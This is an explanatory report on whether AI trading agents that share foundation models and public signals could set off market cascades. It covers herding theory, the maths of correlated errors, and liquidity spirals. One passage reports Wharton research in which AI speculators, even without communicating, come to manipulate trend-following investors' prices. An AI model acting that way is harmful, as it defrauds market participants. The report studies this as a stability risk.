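# AI agents reading the same public signals and the risk of market cascades

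## How agents that read the same signals could set off a cascade

An AI trading agent is software that uses an AI model to choose trades, which it either places itself or prompts a person to place. Many run on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that companies build products on, such as the large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT. A few companies make the leading models. The agents also take in much of the same information, because share prices and headlines are public. Some regulators and economists therefore worry that these agents will buy and sell together, and that in a falling market their selling will push prices down far enough to trigger more selling. A self-reinforcing price move like this is a market cascade.

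In October 1987 institutions held between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", which used a formula to sell shares as prices fell, and a handful of those institutions did a large part of the selling in that month's crash. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, treats the episode as a precedent for a cascade among AI agents, except that the shared system may now be a foundation model chosen by millions of ordinary clients instead of a formula chosen by a few institutions.

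### The agents

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies and describes a loop that trading agents typically follow. The software gathers prices, news text and sometimes chart images, and retrieves notes on its own earlier trades. The LLM then produces a proposed trade with reasons, another module checks the proposal against risk limits and turns it into orders, and the outcome feeds into the next round. Only 80 of the studies met the survey's criteria for a full trading agent with empirical results, which required that the system output trades and that the researchers evaluate those trades against past prices, in a simulation or in a live market.

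The simplest agents in use are chatbots that advise retail investors, who still place the orders themselves. The Japan Times (2025) described Jeremy Leung, a former UBS analyst who could no longer afford a professional data terminal after losing the job and turned to ChatGPT to find shares. Estimates of how common this is vary. The website Investing.com polled 938 US investors, and 24 percent said they used AI investing tools regularly and another 27 percent occasionally, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Survey Indicates Majority of Retail Investors Using AI to Guide Decisions* (2026). YouGov's figure for Americans who invest without an adviser was 14 percent. For the UK, IFA Magazine's *One in four UK retail investors now use AI* reports 23 percent, from a study by the fund manager Fidelity International. Investing.com may have polled mainly its own visitors, who presumably follow markets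 more closely than the average saver, which would explain part of the gap.

Automated portfolio services, or robo-advisers, choose a mix of investments to suit a client's tolerance for risk and adjust it over time. An older robo-adviser might rebalance once a month by fixed rules. With the newer kind that Kohli describes, a client asks a question, and within seconds the agent reads the news, proposes an allocation, checks its risk and executes the trades.

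Large institutions have moved more cautiously. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK firms about their agents for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Only about 100 firms completed the full survey. Of these, 80 percent used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2 percent had given agents broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a Financial Times report. In the speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability,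 said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

In crypto markets, fewer people stand between the software and the trade. The markets run around the clock and let programs connect directly, so an individual can give a bot full control of an account. Not all of these bots use foundation models. For example, Zheng's *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) studies agents that learn to trade by trial and error from hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies.

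### The signals they share

A public signal is information that every trader can see at the same time. For agents that trade shares, the main public signals are prices, trading volumes, company filings, news and social media posts. Crypto agents can also read on-chain data, the public record of transfers and loans on a blockchain. Another signal they can use is the funding rate, a regular payment between traders betting on a rise and those betting on a fall, which shows which side has become crowded. A private signal is information that only one trader has, such as a fund's own research.

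Kohli distinguishes three ways agents can be alike. They may share data and risk formulas, a foundation model, or automatic rules for cutting positions. Agents can be alike in one way and differ in another. For example, two agents that run on different foundation models will get the same risk estimate on the same evening if they apply the same standard formula to the same recent returns.

AI use is concentrated among a few providers. One provider accounted for 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, according to StatCounter figures cited by Kohli. That gives a Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, of 0.66, where 1 means that a single provider has the whole market. Among businesses that buy access to models, the index is about 0.28, though three providers still took 88 percent of the spending. In the UK survey, third parties supplied 53 percent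 of the AI systems that firms rated most important (Wraight 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Firms that share a supplier may still reach different conclusions, since they can feed the same model different data and instructions.

### Order flow, depth and forced selling

Every sale has a buyer, but the price moves according to which side is in more of a hurry to trade. Order flow is the balance between traders who insist on buying now and those who insist on selling now. They trade against standing offers from more patient participants, and the quantity on offer near the current price is the market's depth. When impatient sellers use up the best offers to buy, the next sale takes place at a lower price.

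The size of that move is the price impact. In its simplest form, which Kohli uses for theoretical results, it is

Δp = λQ/D

where Δp is the change in price, Q the net quantity that traders buy or sell, D the depth and λ a constant. Suppose that $5 million of net selling lowers a price by 1 percent. If half the standing offers then disappear, another $5 million lowers it by 2 percent. For large orders, impact tends to grow more slowly than the order does, roughly with its square root, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. Kohli's simulations use this square-root rule and also scale the impact by recent volatility (how much prices have been swinging), because the same order does more damage in a turbulent market. The effect fades as new offers arrive, which is why selling slowly costs less than selling at once.

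A fall in price can force people to sell an asset regardless of what they think of it. The most common reason is leverage, or holding a position partly with borrowed money. Suppose an investor puts up $20, borrows $80 and buys $100 of shares. The lender requires the investor's own stake, called the margin, to be at least 15 percent of the position. If the shares fall 10 percent to $90, the debt is still $80, so the stake shrinks to $10, or 11 percent. The investor must then add $3.50 in cash or sell about $23 of shares, roughly a quarter of the position, to repay debt. On crypto exchanges, software makes these forced sales automatically, a process called liquidation.

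The Bank of England's July 2026 stability report noted a significant increase in equity market leverage since December 2025 (summarised in Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

Investors with no debt can also be forced to sell if they have adopted a risk overlay, an automatic rule that cuts a position when losses or volatility pass a limit. One such rule in Kohli's model is a volatility target. A client who normally keeps 60 percent of the portfolio in shares has a target of 12 percent, and if the portfolio's estimated volatility reaches 24 percent, the rule halves the risky holdings. Another rule halves them once the client has lost more than 15 percent from the portfolio's peak value. Each rule is sensible for one person, but when many people's rules respond to the same number on the same day, their selling raises volatility and deepens losses for investors whose rules have not yet triggered.

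### Four things that go by the name of herding

People use "herding" for at least four different things, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

Herding in the strict sense means ignoring one's own private signal to follow other traders. Hansen and Lee (2025) use this definition in their Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. For example, an analyst whose own research shows that a company is overpriced might buy anyway because every other fund seems to be buying. This can be reasonable if the others probably know something, which is the starting point of the theory of information cascades. Hansen and Lee also distinguish herding from momentum trading, where a trader responds only to past prices.

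In a common response, traders act alike without copying one another because they read the same public signal in the same way. For example, a central bank raises interest rates, a thousand agents parse the announcement, and all of them sell bonds within the minute. Economists sometimes call this "spurious herding". In a record of trades, it looks the same as real herding, where traders do copy one another. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know what each trader privately believed, which is possible in a laboratory but hardly ever on an exchange.

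A position is crowded when many traders hold it, however they came to own it. In August 2007, some quantitative funds, which pick shares using statistical formulas, held similar portfolios. When they cut their positions at the same time, each fund's selling pushed down the prices of shares the others held.

Collusion is coordination for joint profit. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research in which informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices have risen. Two programs might both buy to start a rise, then sell to the trend-followers it attracts. Hansen and Lee treat collusion as deliberate, a description that is hard to apply to software. 凤凰网 reports that in the Wharton simulations, programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices by repeatedly responding to one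 another's trades.

Officials do not always say which of these they mean. Breeden told a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that the Bank of England's tests of AI agents will focus on "herding" that could amplify selloffs, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Breeden's June speech described agents that respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers, so common response seems to be at least part of what the Bank means. Common response is also the meaning closest to the worry about shared foundation models.

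### The chain that has to hold

Shared models and shared signals produce a cascade only if four further things are true.

1. The agents' decisions are alike. Given the same news, agents must reach similar conclusions more often than human investors do. This could fail if the client's own circumstances shape the answer enough; Kohli's model, for instance, attributes 40 percent of the variation in agents' views to the individual client. Researchers can test this link directly, by putting identical questions to different models and by running laboratory experiments in which models trade.

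2. The likeness shows in their orders. Two clients who get the same advice may own different things, and one of them may ignore it. Timing matters as well. The traditional robo-adviser in Kohli's comparison reviews each client once every 21 trading days on a staggered schedule, so identical opinions reach the market spread over a month. Simulated markets and records of real accounts bear on this link.

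3. The orders are large relative to market depth. Perfectly synchronised agents that account for a thousandth of trading in a deep market will barely move it. The adoption surveys help less than one might hope, because they count users and not dollars. The better evidence is live trading data, along with estimates of how much of the market agents control and how deep that market is on a bad day.

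4. The price move triggers more selling. Otherwise the agents cause a single drop, from which prices may well recover. What matters here is the feedback strength, the further fall caused by the selling that a fall of one unit triggers. Theory shows when this makes a fall run away. Past crashes, simulations and crypto liquidations give some idea of how strong it is in practice.

The second link in the list can hold without the first, because shared risk overlays can make agents' orders alike even when their opinions differ. The sellers in the fourth link need not be AI agents. If agents push a price down by 5 percent, leveraged human investors may then sell and push it down further.

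### Two starting positions

On one view, shared models amplify shocks because agents that would once have differed now respond together, faster than people can step in. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, considers current use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited. But in November 2026 it warned that widespread use could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond. It judged that this harm could occur even if each agent works as intended. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, has raised the possibility that trading agents will also threaten the supply of liquidity. Liquidity is the ease of trading without moving the price, so this would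 weaken the market at the third link.

The opposing view is that AI agents could steady markets, because people often trade on emotion. Hansen and Lee use Keynes's phrase "animal spirits" for the moods that have fed bubbles and panics since the tulip mania. If decisions based on instructions and calculation replace some of that human intuition, prices might stay closer to what assets are worth. An agent with a sound estimate of a share's value has a reason to buy when panic pushes the price below it, and many such agents would add market depth when it is scarcest. Hansen and Lee also raise the objection that LLMs learn from social media as well as academic research, and that much of their later training rewards engagement and persuasion, so they may inherit the same moods.

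Both sides can accept that the models are alike. They disagree about which behavior the models share, because a thousand identical agents will steady a market if they buy when prices drop, but not if they sell. The absence of herding in the strict sense doesn't settle the dispute, because an agent can rely entirely on its own reading of the news and still sell at the same moment as every other agent that reads the news the same way.

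## When following the crowd is rational: the theory of information cascades

Two papers published in 1992 showed that perfectly rational people can herd, even though herding in the strict sense means ignoring information they have. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows there is a 51 percent chance that A is the better one, and each person also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable. Of 100 people, 99 have a tip that favours B, but the one whose tip favours A arrives first and goes into A.

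The second person can work out that the first person's tip was for A. It cancels the second person's own tip for B, which leaves only the 51 percent, so the second person also picks A. The second person would have picked A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from that choice and faces the same problem. All 100 people end up in A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed the tip for B anyway, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after that. Banerjee calls this a "herd externality" because ignoring the tip did the second person no harm but deprived everyone who chose later of a piece of evidence.

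A run of decisions like this is an information cascade. Each person rationally disregards their own signal, so later decisions reveal nothing new.

### A worked example

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses a model simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose people in a line decide, one at a time, whether to buy a share at a fixed price of 0.50. The share is worth either 1 or 0, with equal chances. Each person has a private signal, good or bad, which is right 70 percent of the time. People see the decisions made before theirs but not the signals behind them, and anyone who finds buying and not buying equally good tosses a coin.

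The first person buys on a good signal and declines on a bad one, so the second person can infer that signal from the choice. Suppose the first person bought. If the second person also has a good signal, they buy too. If their signal is bad, the two signals cancel and the second person tosses a coin to decide.

What the third person does depends on the first two decisions. If one person bought and the other declined, their signals must have been opposite and cancel out, so the third person relies on their own signal, as the first did. If both bought, the first had a good signal and the second probably did too, though the second may have had a bad signal and bought because of the coin toss. After two purchases, the chance that the share is worth 1 is 75 percent. If the third person has a bad signal, that chance falls only to 57 percent, and at a price of 0.50 the share is still worth buying.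 The third person therefore buys whatever their signal, which starts the cascade.

The probabilities follow directly. Suppose the share really is worth 1, and write p for the accuracy of a signal. Two purchases in a row, which start a correct cascade, require a good first signal and then either a good second signal or a bad one with a lucky toss:

p × [p + (1 − p)/2] = 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595

By the same reasoning, the chance of two refusals, which start a wrong cascade, is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. The chance that no cascade has started after two people is p(1 − p) = 0.21. If none has, the process starts again with the next two people, so the chance of still having no cascade is multiplied by 0.21 with each pair.

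| People who have decided | Correct cascade | Wrong cascade | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.195 | 0.210 |
| 4 | 0.720 | 0.236 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.753 | 0.247 | 0.0004 |

About 25 percent of cascades are wrong. A person acting alone on a private signal would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so seeing the choices of even a large crowd barely helps. Yet a majority vote of 21 independent signals would be wrong only about 3 percent of the time. The crowd has enough information to do much better, but people's choices stop revealing their private signals after the first few people have chosen.

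Crowds make much better choices when people can see earlier signals and not just earlier decisions. Even when someone acts against their own signal, others can still see it, and enough contrary signals will eventually change what the crowd does. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues point out in their 2021 review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that people who can see earlier signals also end up behaving alike, but they settle on the correct choice. They call any lasting convergence a herd and reserve "cascade" for cases where people act regardless of their private signals. Uniform behavior alone is therefore not evidence of a cascade.

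A slightly better-informed leader can make matters worse. If the person with the most accurate signal goes first, the second person defers, and everyone's decision rests on that one signal. If the first person's signal is slightly less accurate than everyone else's, the second person decides independently, and later people have more information.

Banerjee's formal model has a similar result for a choice among very many options, only one of which pays. Let a be the chance that a person has a tip and b the chance that a tip is right. However many people take part, the probability that nobody ever finds the right option is

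(1 − a)(1 − b) / [1 − a(1 − b)]

If half the people have tips and half the tips are right, this comes to one third. If the same people had chosen without seeing each other's choices, about a quarter of them would have found the right option. Banerjee shows that preventing the first few people from seeing each other's choices can help, because their choices then give real information to everyone who follows.

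### Why a cascade breaks easily

Once a cascade has started, people learn nothing from further purchases. In the worked example, the public belief that the share is worth 1 is 75 percent after two purchases and still 75 percent after a million.

Now suppose everyone receives a piece of bad news of a kind that is right only 60 percent of the time, which makes it less reliable than any one person's private signal. The public belief drops to 67 percent. A person whose own signal is also bad now puts the chance at 47 percent and declines to buy, while a person with a good signal still buys. People are acting on their own signals again, so the cascade is over. Even if a million people had bought during the cascade, the news only had to offset roughly the last purchase before it began.

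Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with other sources of conformity, such as punishment of people who deviate, or products that become more useful as more people own them. Conformity from those sources grows stronger with each new follower, but a cascade stays as fragile as when it began. They therefore offer cascades as an explanation of sudden reversals, including booms and crashes.

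Occasional public news also makes crowds more accurate. When signals are right 75 percent of the time and there is no public news, 81 percent of cascades are correct. If news arrives on average once per 1,000 people, the line is in a correct cascade 86 percent of the time by the thousandth person, and ten arrivals raise this to 98 percent. The calculation treats each piece of news as independent of the last, so ten articles rewritten from one wire story would not count as ten. Noisy news released before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because early decisions then reveal less about people's own signals.

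### What a moving price changes

Each purchase of a share usually raises its price, whereas a restaurant doesn't become more expensive with each new customer. This difference is enough to remove the simple cascade in share trading.

Now the share and the signals stay the same, but a market maker, a dealer who stands ready to buy and sell, sets the price at the share's expected value given the trades so far. The example ignores the gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices. The first purchase reveals a good signal and raises the price from 0.50 to 0.70. A second trader with a bad signal values the share at 0.50 and sells, while one with a good signal values it at 0.84 and buys, which raises the price to 0.84. After two purchases, a third trader with a bad signal values the share at 0.70, well above its starting value but below the current price, and sells. Because the price already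 reflects everything the earlier trades revealed, each trader's only remaining advantage is their own signal.

*Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) shows that traders do not herd when they are unsure only whether news is good or bad for the asset. It also shows that they can herd when the market maker is unsure whether there is any news.

This can happen with the same numbers. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that nothing has happened, in which case the share is worth 0.50 and people buy and sell at random. There is a 10 percent chance that an event has made the share worth 1 or 0. In that case, all the traders know there has been an event, and each has a signal about its direction that is right 70 percent of the time. The market maker doesn't know whether there has been an event and sees only the orders. Two purchases in a row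 are most likely a coincidence, so the market maker raises the price only to 0.54. The third trader knows that those purchases came from people with signals. With a bad signal, this trader still values the share at 0.70, as before, but the price is now lower than that, so the trader buys despite the signal, which is herding in the strict sense.

The herd ends because each further purchase makes it likelier that something has happened, and the market maker keeps raising the price. By the seventh trader the price has reached 0.73, and anyone with a bad signal goes back to selling. Avery and Zemsky conclude that herding of this kind need not distort prices, because the market allows for trades carrying less information during a herd. Serious mispricing requires a third source of doubt, about the quality of the traders' information. If the market maker cannot tell whether a run of purchases comes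 from many well-informed traders or from poorly informed ones following each other, the price can overshoot for a while.

So on a liquid exchange, a cascade of the kind described in 1992 should be hard to start and quick to end, unless whoever sets prices misjudges what the orders reveal. This argument covers only voluntary trades, because nobody in these models has borrowed money and so nobody has to sell when the price falls. Hansen and Lee tested LLMs as traders in a market of Avery and Zemsky's type.

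### Too much weight on what everyone knows

Cascades also require people to act in sequence, with later ones watching what earlier ones did. AI agents that receive the same headline in the same second hardly act in sequence. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) fits that situation better because everyone in its model acts at once.

In their model, each person picks a number and wants it to be close to an unknown true state, which could be what a share is really worth. Each also wants it to be close to the numbers other people pick. Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers choose, and a trader who plans to resell next week is in much the same position. Let r, between 0 and 1, be the strength of this wish to match others. The best choice is then

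(1 − r) × (own estimate of the true state) + r × (own estimate of the average choice)

Everyone sees the same public signal, and everyone also has a private one. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error; call it α for the public signal and β for the private one. A person who cared only about the truth would put a weight of α/(α + β) on the public signal. Morris and Shin prove that the only equilibrium puts on it a weight of

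α / (α + β(1 − r))

When the public and private signals are equally precise and r = 0.5, the weight on the public signal is two thirds instead of one half. If the public signal points to a fall of 9 percent and a person's private signal points to no change, that person acts as if expecting a fall of 6 percent instead of 4.5 percent.

The public signal gets extra weight because people also guess what others will guess. If the public and private signals are equally precise, a person's own estimate of the true state is half public signal and half private. Other people's average estimate is half public signal and half true state, because their private signals average out to the true state. The person knows the public signal but must estimate the true state, again half from each signal, so their guess of the average estimate is three quarters public signal. Their guess of others' guesses about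 that average is seven eighths public signal, and the share rises towards one with each further round. The more someone cares about matching others, the more these later rounds count.

Everyone here acts rationally and uses their private signal, so this is not a cascade. Errors in private signals differ from person to person and cancel out in a large group, but an error in the public signal affects everyone. In the example, two thirds of that error passes into the average action.

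Morris and Shin drew a striking conclusion, which is that making public information more precise can leave people further from the truth on average. This happens when

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

Many readers took this as an argument for central banks to say less. Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the mathematics but pointed out that the condition rarely holds. The right-hand side is positive only if r is above one half, meaning that people care more about matching each other than about being right. Its maximum is 1/8, at r = 0.75. So the public signal must have more than eight times the error variance of a single person's private signal for a small increase in its precision to do harm. A central bank with a large research staff is very unlikely to be that much worse informed than one trader. Svensson also showed that if the two signals are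 equally precise, people are always better off with the public one than without it.

Svensson's claim holds in ordinary cases. If the average squared error is 1 when people have only their private signals, then with r = 0.5 an equally precise public signal reduces it to 0.56. Proper weighting would have reduced it to 0.50, so overreaction wastes only a small part of the benefit. In the worst case, with r = 0.75 and a public signal one eighth as precise as the private ones, the error rises to 1.33.

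Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), replying to Svensson, accepted both of his points but returned to a case that the 2002 paper had left to an appendix, in which the errors in the signals are not independent. They considered a flawed "conventional wisdom", meaning an error shared by all the private signals. A central bank can then publish either its best estimate, which contains some of the same error, or a noisier figure free of it. In one of their cases, the best estimate has half the error variance of the noisier figure, yet by their formula publishing it raises people's average squared error from 0.35 to 0.39, because it reinforces the mistake they already share. The result depends on how much of the shared error the central bank's estimate contains. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume a smaller amount, in which case publishing the best estimate helps.

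James and Lawler (2007) moved the argument further towards Morris and Shin. In their model, the central bank can act on its information directly through policy as well as announce it, and they found that announcing it was always undesirable. The dispute is about central banks, and much of it concerns how society should count losses, while both sides accept the weighting formula.

Whether the formula fits AI agents depends largely on r. An agent that only estimates a share's value and trades on the estimate has no incentive to match others, so it would give the public signal no extra weight. An agent told to keep its client's returns close to those of rival funds would have a high r.

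### When private signals are not independent

Several assumptions in these models fit trading software poorly. People in the 1992 models cannot vary how much they invest, but agents can choose the size of their orders as easily as people can. Banerjee notes that herding tends to disappear when choices can vary finely enough to reveal what each person knows. An investor who buys a little on a weak signal and a lot on a strong one reveals more to the market than one who can only buy or not buy, which makes cascades less likely. The most important assumption, made in the basic versions of all the models, is that private signals have independent errors, and its poor fit has the opposite effect.

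Agents built on one foundation model can easily violate the assumption that private signals have independent errors. Suppose two clients give their agents different research notes, and the model behind both tends to read cautious language as bad news. Each client appears to have a private signal, but part of the error is common to both. Morris and Shin briefly consider this structure, in which a private signal is the truth plus a shared error plus an individual one. The shared error behaves like the error in a public signal because it doesn't cancel out across the group, but it is harder to correct for because nobody can see it.

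Agreement counts as evidence when the signals behind it are independent. In Banerjee's model, a person whose tip matches an option someone has already chosen can be sure that it is right, because two independent wrong tips would never point to the same option. Two copies of one AI model, however, can easily make the same mistake. The majority vote of 21 signals is wrong 3 percent of the time if the signals are independent, but 30 percent of the time if all 21 are copies of one signal.

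The flexible price is vulnerable for the same reason. Suppose ten agents in the first market-maker example buy one after another, each on a good signal. If the signals are independent, the share is almost certainly worth 1, and the market maker rightly moves the price above 0.99. If all ten agents rely on the same model's reading of one piece of evidence, they have only one signal among them, and the right price is 0.70. A market maker who knows about the overlap will discount the orders and avoid the error. A market maker who doesn't know will let the price overshoot, much as in Avery and Zemsky's third case, even though none of the agents copied another.

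In principle, then, the damage depends on how much of the agents' error is shared and how well other traders can tell how much is shared. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat a common foundation model as an exposure that cannot be diversified away. In their theory, adding more agents cannot reduce the loss it can cause below a certain level, though their numbers are illustrative and not estimated from real markets.

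## Why shared errors do not average out, and when selling feeds on itself

A group's average judgement is usually better than one member's because individual mistakes partly cancel. How much this protects a market full of AI agents depends on pairwise correlation and feedback strength. Pairwise correlation measures how closely two agents' errors move together, and it determines how large an order the agents can place together by mistake. Feedback strength determines how much further selling then magnifies that order's effect.

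### The correlation floor

Suppose N agents each estimate what a share is worth. Every agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

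As more agents join, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero. The remaining term, ρσ², does not contain N, so adding agents never reduces it. This term is called the correlation floor.

An average of n fully independent agents would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the effective number of decision-makers:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 agents, this is about 10 when ρ = 0.1 and about 2 when ρ = 0.5.

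| Agents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

The effective number of decision-makers cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two agents. At a correlation of 0.1, which would look negligible if only two agents were compared, going from 100 agents to a million adds less than one effective decision-maker.

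The same arithmetic applies to orders. Suppose each of 1,000 agents places a buy or sell order with a standard deviation of $10,000. If the orders are independent, they mostly offset one another and the net order is typically about $316,000. With ρ = 0.1 it is about $3.2 million, and with ρ = 0.5 about $7.1 million. In a market where $5 million of net selling lowers the price by 1 percent, the independent agents would typically move the price by 0.06 percent and the agents with ρ = 0.1 by 0.64 percent.

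### Which kind of likeness does harm

Agents can act alike for good reasons. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, a thousand agents that all buy it will bring the price closer to the right level. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, therefore split each agent's action into a part that corrects mispricing and a remainder. In their model, the price changes each period by the average of the agents' actions, where buying is positive and selling is negative. Each action is

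action = k × (fair value − price) + residual

Here k measures how strongly the agent trades on the gap between fair value and price. (Ross and colleagues write it as λ, which this report uses for price impact.) It is the slope from a regression of the agent's actions on the gap, so the residual is the part of those actions that the gap does not explain, such as reactions to a recent trend, a shortage of cash or the tone of the news. A residual action can be sensible. For example, an agent may manage risk by selling part of a position that has grown too large for the client, whatever its fair value.

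If fair value stays put, the gap evolves as

new gap = (1 − k) × old gap − average residual

With k = 0.5 and no residuals, a $20 gap between price and fair value shrinks to $10 and then to $5. Residuals keep pushing the price away from fair value. Suppose each agent's residual has a standard deviation of $4 and is unrelated to its residual in the previous period. With 1,000 agents whose residuals are independent of each other, the price typically stays within about 15 cents of fair value. If the agents' residuals have a correlation of 0.25 with each other, the typical distance is about $2.30, and raising the number of agents to a million would leave it about the same. The distance grows if residuals persist from one period to the next, for instance because an alarming story stays in the news for a week.

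### Why mixing providers only partly helps

Ross and colleagues then split the residual itself:

residual = model-family part + shared-environment part + individual part

The model-family part comes from architecture and training, so agents built on the same family of models share it. The shared-environment part comes from whatever reaches every agent, regardless of its model family. The individual part is unique to each agent. This breakdown assumes that the parts are unrelated to one another and that the family parts of different families are also unrelated.

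Suppose the family part accounts for 30 percent of the residual variance, the environment part for 20 percent and the individual part for 50 percent. Two agents from the same family share the first two parts, so their residuals have a correlation of 0.5. Two agents from different families share only the environment part, so their correlation is 0.2. If all 1,000 agents run on one family, there are about 2 effective decision-makers. Dividing the agents equally between two families raises this to about 3, and five families raise it to about 4. The number stays below 5 however many families there are, because agents from different families still have a correlation of 0.2.

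Unequal market shares weaken the benefit, because the family part of the floor is multiplied by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of market concentration. If agents were spread across providers as unevenly as Kohli found chatbot users to be (an index of 0.66), these 1,000 agents would amount to about 2.5 effective decision-makers, compared with about 3.5 at the index of 0.28 for business spending.

In the simulated market that Ross and colleagues built, the main shared-environment effect was that all the agents started with the same portfolio, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time. In real markets, equivalent shared conditions would include a common headline, a standard risk formula, a loss limit that many clients have chosen, or a false story that reaches every agent. Switching providers would not remove the false story's effect unless some models were better at recognising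 it as false.

Assuming that different model families make unrelated errors overstates the benefit of diversification, because companies train their models on overlapping data and tune them towards similar human preferences. Ross and colleagues found that two strong models from different companies can be more alike than two weak models from the same company, so some apparent family traits may be common to all the leading models.

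### How a fall feeds on itself

The correlation floor explains how a large joint order can arise by mistake, but not why the price would keep falling afterwards. The price keeps falling only if the fall itself causes more selling.

Suppose a shock lowers the price by s. The fall triggers selling that lowers the price by a further gs, where g is the feedback strength. That second fall triggers selling that lowers it by g²s, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is

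s + gs + g²s + … = s / (1 − g)

A feedback strength of 0.5 doubles the original fall, and 0.8 multiplies it by five. The table starts with a 2 percent shock and counts it as the first round.

| Feedback strength g | Total fall | Rounds until 90 percent of the fall has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 11 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 22 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 45 |

Feedback strength, g, is the net selling that a 1 percent fall triggers, multiplied by the price impact of each dollar sold. In a market where $5 million of selling lowers the price by 1 percent, g is 0.5 if each 1 percent fall triggers $2.5 million of sales. If half the standing offers to buy then disappear, each dollar sold lowers the price twice as much, and g rises to 1 even though a 1 percent fall still triggers the same sales.

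When g is close to 1, a small change in it has a large effect. Moving from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the total fall, so a supervisor whose estimate of g was off by 0.05 could misjudge the damage by a factor of two. At 1 or above, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the sum has no limit. Prices do not fall forever, so g must drop below 1 at some point. One reason is that forced sellers eventually have nothing left to sell. Another is that investors with cash start to buy once the price looks cheap enough, which reduces net selling. If depth holds up, price impact per dollar also declines as orders get larger, following the square-root rule. Exchanges can halt trading, although the sellers may still be waiting when it resumes.

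The effects of the correlation floor and the feedback strength multiply. The 1,000 agents with ρ = 0.1 typically moved the price by 0.64 percent. Feedback of g = 0.8 raises that to 3.2 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for independent agents in the same market.

### Liquidity spirals

In practice g changes during a crisis, largely because the traders who normally absorb selling do so with borrowed money. Brunnermeier and Pedersen modelled this in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009). In their model, some customers want to sell before the eventual buyers arrive, so speculators buy the shares and hold them until then. For each share, the speculators' lenders set a margin large enough to cover all but the worst 1 percent of price moves.

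A fall in price can feed on itself in two ways. In a loss spiral, the lower price reduces the capital of speculators who already own the asset and forces them to sell, which lowers the price further. In a margin spiral, the lower price makes lenders think the asset has become riskier, so they demand more margin. Speculators can then hold less of the asset, and the price falls again. Each spiral worsens the other. In October 1987, the margin on a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose from $5,000 to $15,000.

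Their numerical example shows how abrupt this can be. A share was trading at $130, but bad news has lowered its fair value to $120, and customers want to sell 30 shares at that price. Speculators have $900. At $120, lenders require a margin of about $30 a share, so the speculators can buy about 30 shares, and the price can stay at its fair value.

Suppose the price slips to $100, although fair value is still $120. Lenders see only the price, take the larger move as a sign of higher risk and ask for about $44 of margin a share. The speculators' $900 now covers the margin on only about 20 shares, while customers still want to sell about 25, so the price keeps falling. Below roughly $100, the drop is so large that lenders begin to suspect a temporary shortage of buyers rather than bad news. They lower the margin, and the price settles at about $94.

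With $900 of capital, the price can settle at either $120 or $94. If the speculators first lose $150 elsewhere, it can settle only at the low price. A small loss can therefore cause a sudden large drop. The feedback strength g is near zero while speculators have plenty of capital and can jump above 1 once they run short.

In the model, margins can also steady a market. Lenders who knew that fair value was $120 would ask for less margin at $100 than at $120, because the expected recovery would protect them against loss. Margins become destabilising when lenders cannot tell bad news from a temporary lack of buyers.

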